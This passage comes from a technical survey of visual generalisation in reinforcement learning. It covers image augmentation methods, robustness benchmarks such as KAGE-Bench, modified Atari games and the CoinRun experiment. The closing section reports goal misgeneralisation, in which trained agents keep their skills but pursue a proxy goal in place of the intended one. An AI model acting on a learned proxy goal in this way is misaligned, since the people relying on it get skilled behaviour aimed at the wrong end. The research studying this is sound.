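RAD, Laskin and colleagues' method, crops the images at random and trains on the crops as if they were the originals. DrQ usually shifts the images by a few pixels. It can also average the target over $K$ altered copies of the next observation and the $Q$ estimate over $M$ altered copies of the current one, which reduces the noise from any single alteration.

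Crops and shifts are weak alterations that help agents learn faster but do little to prepare them for new colours or backgrounds. Strong alterations include random convolutions, which change colours and textures, and random overlays, which blend the image half and half with an unrelated photograph. These could teach a network to ignore scenery, but they often disrupt learning.

Hansen and colleagues give two reasons why altering images can harm Q-learning. First, altering the next observation makes the target noisy. As an invented example, suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, and $Q'$ gives the next observation a value of 80 in its original colours, but anything from 60 to 100 when a random convolution recolours it. The target should be about 80, but $Q$ learns from targets that vary between about 60 and 100 depending on the colours. Second, altered images vary much more than the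 originals. If the network can't fit them well, they dominate its updates and worsen its estimates for the original images too.

SODA, Hansen and Wang's method, keeps strong alterations out of policy and value learning entirely. The agent learns the task from images with nothing more than a random crop. In between, a separate exercise trains only the part of the network that extracts features. From a strongly altered image, the network must predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself extracts from the original. If $\hat z$ is the prediction and $z^*$ the features of the original, the loss is

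$$\left\lVert \frac{\hat z}{\lVert \hat z\rVert} - \frac{z^*}{\lVert z^*\rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

This pushes the network to extract the same features whatever the scenery.

SVEA, from Hansen and colleagues, does use strong alterations in value learning, but never in the target. If $\tilde o_t$ is a strongly altered copy of the current observation, its loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(Q(o_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(Q(\tilde o_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2.$$

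Predictions from both versions of the image are trained toward the same stable target. The policy trains only on images without the strong augmentation and benefits from it indirectly through the shared feature extractor. DrAC similarly kept augmented images out of PPO's main objective.

Hansen and colleagues tested the parts of SVEA on the walking task, using random convolutions as the strong alteration. These are average returns over five runs:

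| Version | Training scene | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ with shifts only | 892 | 520 |
| DrQ with convolutions throughout | 560 | 569 |
| Convolutions on the current image only | 596 | 569 |
| Convolutions throughout, with originals mixed in | 927 | 599 |
| SVEA | 833 | 760 |

Random convolutions reduced DrQ's training return from 892 to 560. Removing them only from the target hardly helped, although noisy targets are the first of the two explanations. Mixing in original images fully restored the training return, which suggests that on this task too many altered images did more harm than noisy targets. SVEA combines both changes and did best with new colours, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the test returns have large standard deviations (145 for SVEA and 214 for the version above it).

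### What the augmentation methods achieved

Hansen and colleagues report returns for each of the benchmark's five tasks. Averaging them gives the following figures, with random overlays as the strong alteration for SODA and SVEA:

| Method | Strongly changed colours | Video in the sky | Video everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA | 826 | 810 | 442 |
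| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 468 |

SODA and SVEA made the first two tests fairly easy, but lost about half their return when the video covered the floor as well.

The choice of alteration mattered as much as the choice between these two methods. With random convolutions instead of overlays, SVEA averaged 895 on the colour test but only 687 with video in the sky. A convolution changes colours across the whole image without adding unrelated objects, so it resembles the colour test more than the video test. Overlays worked well on both, even though a blended photograph doesn't resemble a recoloured robot. An alteration therefore doesn't have to imitate the distractor, but it probably has to be varied enough.

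Agents controlling a simulated robot arm had to reach for a mark while the camera position, colours, lighting and background all varied. DrQ succeeded in every training episode and in 60% of test episodes. With random convolutions applied to all its training images, it succeeded in 59% of training episodes and 77% of test episodes, which made its generalisation gap negative. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent had trained only on altered images, so the plain training scene was unfamiliar. SVEA succeeded in every training episode and in 89% of test episodes.

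The type of network made an even larger difference. Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer of similar size, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. On the walking task, DrQ with this network scored 920 in the training scene and 94 with random colours, while SVEA scored 918 and 877. The two agents performed almost equally well in training, but DrQ's behaviour depended on the colours of the training scene.

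### Agents that plan with a learned model

All the agents so far choose an action directly from the current image. Other agents learn a model of how the world responds to their actions. TD-MPC2, for example, converts the image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and its model predicts the next feature vector from the current one and an action. For each new image, TD-MPC2 uses this model to simulate many three-step action sequences, scores them by their predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state, and carries out the first action of a promising sequence.

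Park and colleagues argue that distractors harm such agents twice. A strange background first distorts the feature vector. The model then predicts the next vector from the distorted one and feeds that prediction back into itself, so the error can grow at each imagined step. Suppose the distractor shifts the first vector by a distance $\varepsilon$, and the model multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most $L$ per step. After $h$ steps, the imagined futures with and without the distractor can differ by as much as

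$$L^h\varepsilon.$$

If $L$ is 1.5, an initial error of 0.1 can grow to 0.34 after three steps and to 5.8 after ten. If $L$ is below 1, the error shrinks. But the model was trained only on vectors from clean images, so nothing in its training keeps $L$ small for unfamiliar ones. The planner can then choose a bad sequence because its predicted score is wrong.

VIGOR adds three things to TD-MPC2's training. First, it shifts every image slightly and overlays a photograph on half of them. Second, it trains the model to predict, at each imagined step, the features of the real later image without an overlay, whether or not the starting image has one. Third, it uses a loss adapted from SODA to make the features of an image with an overlay match those of the same image without one. The agent trains only in clean simulated scenes, never in the test scenes.

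The tests cover the seven types of distractor in the table of benchmarks. On six DeepMind Control tasks, each type has an easy and a hard version. On four tasks from Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, predefined scenes combine several distractors at three levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the average returns over all tasks and distractors, with ten runs per method:

| Method | Learns a model | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
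|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| SVEA | No | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM | No | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Yes | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| Maximum possible | – | 1,000 | 500 |

The Robosuite maximum assumes the simulator's default reward scale, which allows at most 1 point in each of the 500 steps. These limits are not realistic targets for every task. For example, a running robot needs time to reach full speed.

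On the DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR scored 178.5 points higher than TD-MPC2, the method it builds on, but only 25.6 points higher than SRM, the next best existing method. SRM learns no model and trains on images with random bands of spatial frequencies removed. On the pole swing-up task, VIGOR scored 746.0 and SRM 745.7.

On Robosuite, VIGOR leads by 40 points, and about nine tenths of that lead comes from two of the four tasks, inserting a peg and opening a door. Scores for lifting a cube and fitting a nut onto a peg remained very low, at 35.4 and 15.5. The interquartile mean is 58.7 for VIGOR and 50.5 for SRM, and their confidence intervals overlap. Every method scored at least 128 on the peg insertion task, while some scored about 1 on the door task, so the peg reward probably also gives credit for coming close. Knowing a random policy's scores would help to interpret these results.

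### How much comes from planning errors

The results are consistent with compounding errors but don't establish that they are the main problem. TD-MPC2 without VIGOR scored lowest on both benchmarks (599.1 and 40.2), but DrQ-v2, which has no model and uses only small shifts as augmentation, scored almost as low (626.1 and 41.0). Strong augmentation may therefore explain much of the gap between the weak and strong methods.

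Park and colleagues provide better evidence by removing parts of VIGOR on two tasks from each benchmark. Without the requirement on imagined steps, the agent kept 89% of its return on the DeepMind Control tasks but only 46% on Robosuite. Without the requirement on image features, it kept 93% on DeepMind Control and 88% on Robosuite. Training the model to predict consistently therefore mattered a great deal in the harder Robosuite scenes. Putting overlays on every image instead of half also hurt, leaving only 62% of the full method's return on the DeepMind Control tasks, so VIGOR, like SVEA, needs some images without strong alterations.

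Park and colleagues also trained VIGOR agents that planned three, five or ten steps ahead, and all reached similar returns. However, they compared learning curves, not performance with distractors. A more direct test would make the original TD-MPC2 plan further ahead and measure whether the same distractors then reduce performance more.

Errors can also persist without planning, as in DreamerV3. Its policy trains on experience simulated by its model, but chooses actions directly at test time. DreamerV3 updates its memory with every image, so a misread image can affect later decisions. VIGOR raised DreamerV3's average score on both benchmarks, although its score for lifting a cube fell from 23.7 to 12.6.

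### Backgrounds and camera angles that remain difficult

Video backgrounds are the only type of distractor on which VIGOR clearly trailed the best method. In the hard version, TD-MPC2's normalised performance was about 5%, compared with about 79% for SimGRL, a model-free method that trains on shifted photo overlays.

Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness doesn't depend on the choice of augmentation, because versions with random convolutions or SRM's frequency masks also did well on average over three tasks. But their results for each distractor show that the performance of the random-convolution version dropped sharply on video backgrounds, as did that of SVEA's. The consistency training helps with several kinds of augmentation, but the augmentation still influences which distractors the agent can handle.

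The seven distractor types include small shifts of the camera's focus but not rotations. Rotating the camera changes how the robot itself looks, whereas changing the background does not. In the model of Song and colleagues, a rotation alters the useful part of the observation, $f$, as well as the irrelevant part. Limbs look shorter, and objects that were side by side may overlap. In some pole-balancing episodes, the agent leaves the picture entirely, so its position cannot be recovered from the image. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera at the start of an episode or let it drift, every method performed much worse, and none controlled the robots reliably.

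## KAGE-Bench: changing one visual factor at a time

When the camera, colours and background change together, you can't tell from a drop in return which change caused it. Procgen also changes the layout. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform game in which an experimenter can change one visual setting while the physics, reward and rest of the picture stay the same.

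### The game and its reward

The character runs to the right over ground that rises and falls in steps. At each time step, the agent sees only the current frame, a 128 × 128 colour image, and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. Every episode lasts 500 time steps. The character covers about one pixel per time step, so a perfect run is about 500 pixels long. An episode counts as a success if the character gets at least 490 pixels from its start.

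With the default settings, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 0.2\,\Delta_t - 10\,[\text{jump}] - 0.1 - 5\,[\text{no horizontal movement}],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance covered beyond the furthest point reached so far, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect run earns 100 points for distance and loses 50 to the time cost, and every step with the jump button pressed costs another 10. The best agents end up with a return of about −10, which leaves room for roughly six jumps. Random play scores −3,892 and never succeeds.

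The game has 93 adjustable parameters and comes with 128 background images and 27 animated characters. It runs entirely on a graphics processor, at up to 33 million steps per second. Training is much slower, at about 52,000 steps per second, because the network takes most of the time.

The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of settings, with one visual parameter changed within each pair. The agent trains in one setting and is also tested, zero-shot, in the other. The pairs form six groups: the character's appearance, the background, distractors (other characters or moving shapes), lighting effects, filters over the whole image such as brightness or hue, and the colour of the ground. Cherepanov and colleagues call the last group "layout", although the shape of the ground does not change.

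### Why the whole gap comes from the picture

Song and colleagues had already studied tasks in which only the observation varies. Cherepanov and colleagues prove what follows from this design by converting a policy that takes pixels as input into a policy over latent states.

In latent state $s$, the renderer with visual setting $\xi$ draws image $o$ with probability $O_\xi(o\mid s)$. The pixel policy then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid o)$. Averaging over the possible images gives the chance of each action in that state:

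$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s).$$

The next state depends on the current state and the action, not on the image. Playing from images therefore produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as following $\pi_\xi$ in a version of the game without images. Return, distance, success and anything else computed from those sequences are also the same. If the test uses another setting $\xi'$, the gap is exactly the difference in performance between $\pi_\xi$ and $\pi_{\xi'}$ in the same game.

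An invented game has two latent states, flat ground ahead and a step ahead. The pixel policy always runs when the image shows flat ground. It jumps with probability 0.9 when the image shows a dark step and 0.1 when the image shows a bright one. The training renderer draws every step dark. The test renderer adds a flickering light that makes the step look bright in half the images.

| Latent state | Chance of jumping, training | Chance of jumping, test |
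|---|---|---|
| Flat ground ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Step ahead | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

Both columns use the same network and game. The light only lowers the agent's chance of jumping at a given step, and any loss of return or success follows from that.

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this kind of change directly by comparing the actions an agent chooses when it sees the same state with the original visuals and with new colours or a video background. DrQ's actions changed a great deal at almost every step of an episode, while SVEA's changed much less, which fits their test returns.

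The proof assumes a policy without memory and an image that depends only on the current state and noise drawn independently at each step. Some KAGE-Bench settings instead pick one background at random for a whole episode. The theorem then applies to each background separately, and the reported score is an average over them. The theorem also doesn't distinguish failures where the agent misreads a clear image from failures where the image no longer contains the information the agent needs.

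### What broke the PPO agent

Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent with a convolutional network on each pair ten times, for 25 million steps per run. The relative loss is the fall in success rate divided by the success rate in the training setting.

| Group | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Relative loss of success | Distance, training | Distance, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
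| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 431 | 381 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 426 | 338 |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 452 | 434 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 463 | 323 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 414 | 397 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 397 | 387 |

On many pairs, the average training success rate and its standard error are what one would get if most runs succeeded in every episode and the others in none. For example, eight perfect runs and two complete failures give 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, and both figures recur in the results. A rate of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a typical agent finished four episodes in five. All nine filter pairs are listed with the same unfiltered training setting, yet their training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00, apparently because different numbers of runs failed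 to learn the game. The relative loss largely corrects for this, since a failed run adds nothing to either success rate.

The pairs within a group can differ far more than the groups do. These are five of the ten background pairs:

| Training background | Test background | Success, training | Success, test | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
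| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |

The second and third rows use the same test colours. Agents trained on black almost never succeeded with them, while agents trained on three other colours mostly did. Training on even a single background image worked far better than training on black. On a black background, every coloured pixel belongs to the ground or the character, so an agent can learn to treat anything that isn't black as an object. This probably explains why the agents trained on black did so badly, because that rule fails on any other background. With a background image, the rule would already fail during training.

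In half of the background pairs, the agent trains on a black background and loses between 92% and 99% of its success. In the other half it loses at most 19%, so the group's average loss of 53.3% is not typical of either half. If the benchmark contained only the pairs with black training backgrounds, background would have the largest loss of all six groups, at about 96%.

Distractors did little harm when they were easy to tell from the player or stayed at fixed places in the level. Adding 27 kinds of characters to the level had no effect on success. Skeletons that stayed on screen and looked like the agent's own skeleton cut success by 31%, and seven moving shapes identical to the agent's teal circle cut it by 92%. The last drop may be because a single frame doesn't show which circle is the player. A person could find out by pressing a button and watching which circle responds, but this agent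 sees one frame at a time and has no memory.

### How distance can hold up while success collapses

With filters, the agents still covered 88% of their usual distance, but their success rate fell by 87%. Success fell much further than distance because an episode succeeds only if the agent covers at least 490 pixels, and a perfect run covers about 500 in 500 steps. An agent can therefore lose only about 10 steps before it fails.

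Suppose the invented game has 12 steps to climb, and the agent loses one time step for every failed attempt. An agent that jumps with probability 0.9 loses 1.3 time steps on average and almost always succeeds. With a probability of 0.5, it loses 12 time steps on average, which reduces its average distance only from 499 to 488 pixels, but its success rate falls to 42%. With a probability of 0.2, it covers 452 pixels on average but succeeds in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

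The pair that removes all colour from the image shows the same pattern. Average distance fell from 499 to 436, success from 1.00 to 0.02, and return from −9 to −603. Random play scores a return of −3,892, so on a scale where random play is 0 and the training return is 1, the agent would still score 0.85 without colour. A benchmark that reported only this normalised return would make an agent that hardly ever finishes look fairly robust.

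Success rate can mislead in the other direction, because it counts an agent that stops 11 pixels short the same as one that never moves. A 98% drop in success here can therefore overstate the loss of skill, and a lower threshold would have produced much smaller losses on some pairs. Cherepanov and colleagues say they did not tune the threshold to exaggerate the gaps, and it does measure near-complete runs.

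The KAGE-Bench paper also tests a policy that ignores the image and always runs right while jumping. It succeeds in 59% of episodes, which is more often than the trained agents succeed in the test settings in five of the six groups. Its visual gap is zero, but its return is about −5,000, worse than random play, because it incurs the jump penalty at every step. A visual benchmark with a shaped reward needs to report both success and return, because success alone would not reveal the problem with this policy, and return alone would not reveal the problem with the agent that loses its colours.

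### Augmentation on the hardest pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues then tried augmentation on the eight hardest settings. One version of RAD covers a random rectangle of each image with a random colour. With this patch masking, PPO had an average success of 1.00 in every training setting, so the masking also prevented the failed runs. The table shows success in six of the eight test settings.

| Change at test | PPO | PPO with patch masking |
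|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the agent | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four coloured lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Bright light at the centre | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hue shifted by 180 degrees | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In the other two settings, which replace a black background, masking raised the return from −1,979 to −304 and from −1,489 to −261. Masking helped in seven of the eight settings, but large gaps remained. Plain PPO had succeeded in at most 6% of test episodes in those seven, so there was little room to do worse. Masking made the agent much worse on the red ground, the only setting where plain PPO had any real success.

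Random coloured rectangles may teach the network to disregard patches of unfamiliar colour, including red ground. The hue result fits this explanation, because a 180-degree shift turns cyan into red. Random convolutions caused a similar problem in the jumping game of Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, where the right action depended on the obstacle's colour. In KAGE-Bench it doesn't depend on colour, but the agent still has to recognise the ground.

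Four other methods failed to learn the game, with training success of about 0.01. They were PPO with randomly cropped and resized images, DrQ, SVEA, and CURL, which trains a network to match two crops of the same image. Cherepanov and colleagues blame image alterations that move things around the screen. The agent needs exact positions to judge its distance from a step and time a jump, and a crop sometimes removes the character from the picture.

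The comparison between the two versions of PPO supports this, since one learned with masking and the other failed with cropping. The evidence from DrQ, SVEA and CURL is weaker. These methods learn action values and ran on different code, connected to the game through a wrapper. They were also not tested without spatial augmentation, so they might have failed to learn the game anyway. Moving the image does not always prevent learning in platform games. The winning entry in the NeurIPS 2020 competition used random shifts on Procgen, which includes four platform games.

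### Best checkpoints and chosen pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent periodically during training and recorded the highest value of every measure, separately for the training and test settings. The success rates above come from these peaks, not from the final networks. They chose this method to see how well an agent can transfer at its best, because performance on the test setting can peak early and then decline. A reported gap may therefore combine the training score of one checkpoint with the test score of another, and possibly no single network had that gap.

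Taking the maximum also favours evaluations that scored high by luck. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such scores are not comparable with scores at the end of training. Their example is CURL, whose published Atari results used the best of ten evaluations. When they applied the same rule to CURL's baseline, it scored far above CURL's published results. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of the average of its last five raised mean success by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Some of that increase came from agents that did get worse late in training, rather than from luck.

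Luck probably matters less in KAGE-Bench. Each run is tested only about five times, once every 300 updates, and each test covers 128 episodes, so chance differences between episodes should add no more than about five points to a success rate. Agents that learned the game already scored close to 1.00 in the training setting, so taking the maximum can add little there. It therefore mostly raises the test scores, and the gaps for the final networks may have been larger than the published gaps.

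The choice of pairs has more influence on the ranking of the groups. Cherepanov and colleagues selected them after a pilot study with the same PPO agent, aiming to mix severe and mild cases. The group averages apply only to that selection, and another agent might have led to a different one. The settings also have no common scale of strength. Several filters are at the end of their range, including full brightness and no saturation. The vignette, which darkens the edges of the image, has a strength of 10, although the configuration file's notes give an expected range of about 0 to 1. It is unclear whether this is a larger change than swapping a circle for a skeleton, so the higher loss for filters is not evidence that agents are inherently more sensitive to them.

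Layout has a single pair, with cyan ground in training and red ground in the test, so there is no evidence about any other colour. The results summary gives layout a standard error of zero because that error measures variation between pairs. Across the ten runs, the standard error of its test success is 0.08.

The results also all come from one game. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against reading the order of the groups as a general ranking, and other experiments that changed one factor at a time found different orders. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020), every method handled new lighting well on six simulated control tasks, whereas lighting effects reduced the KAGE-Bench agents' success by 80.5%. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) studied robots that learned from demonstrations. New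 lighting and distracting objects were among the easier changes, while a new table texture reduced success to 52.8% and a new camera orientation to 45.8%. KAGE-Bench has no camera changes, but Cherepanov and colleagues list shifts in geometry and perspective as future extensions.

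## Shortcuts exposed by changing the game: simplified Atari and the moved coin

KAGE-Bench changes only the picture, so it can't detect an agent that reads the picture correctly but has learned the wrong rule. For example, an agent may have learned to copy its opponent instead of watching the ball. As long as the opponent tracks the ball, both rules lead to much the same moves and the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the game so that the rules lead to different moves.

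However, a changed game may also be harder, which makes a low score ambiguous. This problem affects Farebrother and colleagues' early tests of deep Q-networks in unfamiliar modes of Atari games. Across 48 Atari games, there are 414 combinations of mode and difficulty. Game designers created these combinations to entertain people, so no researcher could have tailored them to expose a particular weakness. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agents scored 15.8 in a mode with different traffic, while agents trained in that mode scored 29.9. In *Hero*, they scored 82 in a mode that starts at level 5, while agents trained there scored 1,425. These comparisons show that agents can learn the new modes. But an agent may fail on level 5 of *Hero* because it never practised the skills needed there, rather than because it relied on a shortcut.

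### Making Atari games easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly tested agents on simplified games. They count a change as a simplification if people play at least as well after it. If an agent does worse after such a change, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

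The games' source code is not public, so the researchers edit the console's memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take some work. *Pong* stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. The collection began with 50 variants of 16 games and had grown to more than 224 variants of over 33 games by 2025.

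### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, and the agent's return is its own points minus the opponent's.

The computer opponent is programmed to move up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below. Its paddle therefore stays close to the ball's height, and an agent can return the ball by lining up with the opponent. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that agents rely on this shortcut.

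To test for it, the researchers made a variant called Lazy Enemy, in which the opponent's paddle stays still after hitting the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The ball moves as before, so an agent that watches the ball should have no trouble. In the 2025 experiments, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15. Agents that trained on Lazy Enemy from the start scored 18.1 in the 2024 experiments, so the variant is no harder to learn than the original.

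Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play. As with the *Sonic* timer, it took a change to the game to show what the agent depended on.

The test establishes that the agents depend on how the opponent moves, but it is weaker evidence that they copy its height. In training, they never saw the opponent stay still as their turn approached, and the novelty alone could disrupt a network's play. Either way, the agents use something that has no effect on where the ball will go. Some do so less than others. IMPALA, the training algorithm that the IMPALA-CNN was originally designed for, fell only from 9 to 6.

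### Agents and people on the same variants

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels on 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, and played the variants zero-shot. (The text mentions 30 variants and a figure caption 32. The full results list 32.)

The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

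The table shows scores on the original game and then on the variant, for nine of the 15 games.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Boxing*: player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
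| *Space Invaders*: shields shifted by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Seaquest*: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| *Bank Heist*: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

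People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Those two variants therefore don't meet the researchers' definition of a simplification, although the agents' scores fell far more than people's did.

Every algorithm scored lower on the variants overall. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate the performance change

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{var}} - R_{\text{var}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

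where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of random play on the same version. Random play scores −20.6 on both versions of *Pong*. PPO's lead over it shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA loses 10%, and people gain 55%.

IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, yet its average over all the variants stayed above human level. That average can mislead, because "human level" means the scores of professional testers on the original games, and some variants award more points. In *Asterix*, for example, replacing the hero with Obelix raises the score of random play from 219 to 2,063. The formula for performance change subtracts the random score, but it also doesn't correct for larger rewards.

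A comparison with the study's own participants is easier to interpret. IMPALA outscored them on 12 of the 15 original games but on only five of the variants. Of the ten variants it lost, *Freeway*, *Boxing* and *Ms. Pac-Man* were close.

IMPALA's relative robustness is hard to explain because IMPALA differs from most of the other agents in both its network and its algorithm. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the network matters more than the choice of algorithm, but they also point to features of the algorithm, such as how it corrects for slightly outdated data. The paper is also inconsistent about PPO's network, which is Nature-CNN according to the main text and an IMPALA-style network according to the appendix. Training both networks with both algorithms would help to separate the two explanations.

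### How fair the human comparison is

People had some advantages over the agents. They could learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They also always played the variant last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. And the sample instruction page for *Freeway* told participants that all the cars had stopped.

These differences matter more for comparing who adapts faster than for the study's main purpose, checking that the variants are not harder. Practice is unlikely to explain why people's scores in *Kangaroo* rose fivefold. But in *Pong* and *Boxing* the human gains were small, and the participants played both versions poorly. Against the lazy opponent in *Pong*, they scored −12.2, not far from PPO's −15. The evidence against PPO in that game is mainly its fall from 18 and the success of agents trained on the variant.

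### When a simpler game removes the reward

A change that makes a game easier for people can remove what an agent learned to earn points from. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey and also earns points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, people walked to the joey, but agents that had learned to punch monkeys could no longer earn points that way. Agents in *Seaquest* had similarly earned points by shooting the enemies that the variant removes.

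The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agent was right to do it, and it would be odd to call this a shortcut in the same sense as following the opponent's paddle. A score of 0 without monkeys shows that the agent never learned to reach the joey, which is a real limitation, but the original game had not required it to. In the 2024 experiments, even PPO agents trained on the danger-free *Kangaroo* for 10 million frames scored 0. That variant may be easy for a person who understands the aim but hard for an algorithm that has to find a distant reward by chance.

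The colour changes and the lazy opponent are better evidence of shortcuts because they leave the rewards where they were. The same is true of a change to *Space Invaders* that moves the protective shields three pixels to the right, which many people would not notice. This shift cut the score of deep Q-networks from 4,173 to 475, though PPO and IMPALA lost much less.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn that some changes to a game alter its objective or best strategy, and they recommend reporting changes to the visuals, rules and rewards separately. Their project rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change the rules in the code instead of the memory. For example, they can move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, even though the original game doesn't keep the ladders' positions in memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again performed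 worse on most of the variants. But these agents trained without sticky actions, so memorised sequences of moves may account for some of the loss.

### Agents that see objects

If agents fail because they rely on particular pixels, giving them information about objects instead might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that received such information. Some saw an image with masks marking the objects, and others received a list of objects with their positions and sizes.

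These agents coped well with new colours. In *Breakout*, PPO with binary masks scored 259 on the original and 256 with a red paddle and ball, while ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4. Masks also helped with the lazy opponent in *Pong*, where PPO with binary masks fell from 19 to 12, while ordinary PPO fell to −15.

They still failed under most rule changes. When the cars in *Freeway* stood still, the score of the agent with binary masks fell from 33 to 0. A mask shows the agent where the cars are but not that a stationary car is harmless. The most robust agents, called SCoBots, choose actions with decision trees based on objects and their relations. Their scores fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Later work tests new designs of this kind on the variants. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original Atari games and then tests them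 on HackAtari versions.

### The moved coin

The best-known experiment of this type changes only the position of the coin that earns the reward in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the character could reach.

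The agents still jumped over pits and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

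The success rate alone hardly shows the problem. A paper titled *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident, so it could succeed in well over half of levels while ignoring the coin completely. The small difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

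Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agents were heading for by letting the character walk through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it continued through it. An agent that was trying to reach the wall would have stopped there or turned back.

The agent's value estimates suggested yet another goal, the end wall. They were highest near it, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The policy therefore moved the agent away from the place with the highest estimated value. This inconsistency did no harm during training because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were all in the same place.

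### Why held-out levels miss it

An ordinary test on new levels can't reveal this failure. Compare a policy $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ that goes to the coin with a policy $\pi_{\text{right}}$ that goes right, and suppose both are equally good at avoiding obstacles. For any set $C$ of levels with the coin at the right-hand end,

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi_{\text{right}}, C) = \mathbf{R}(\pi_{\text{coin}}, C).$$

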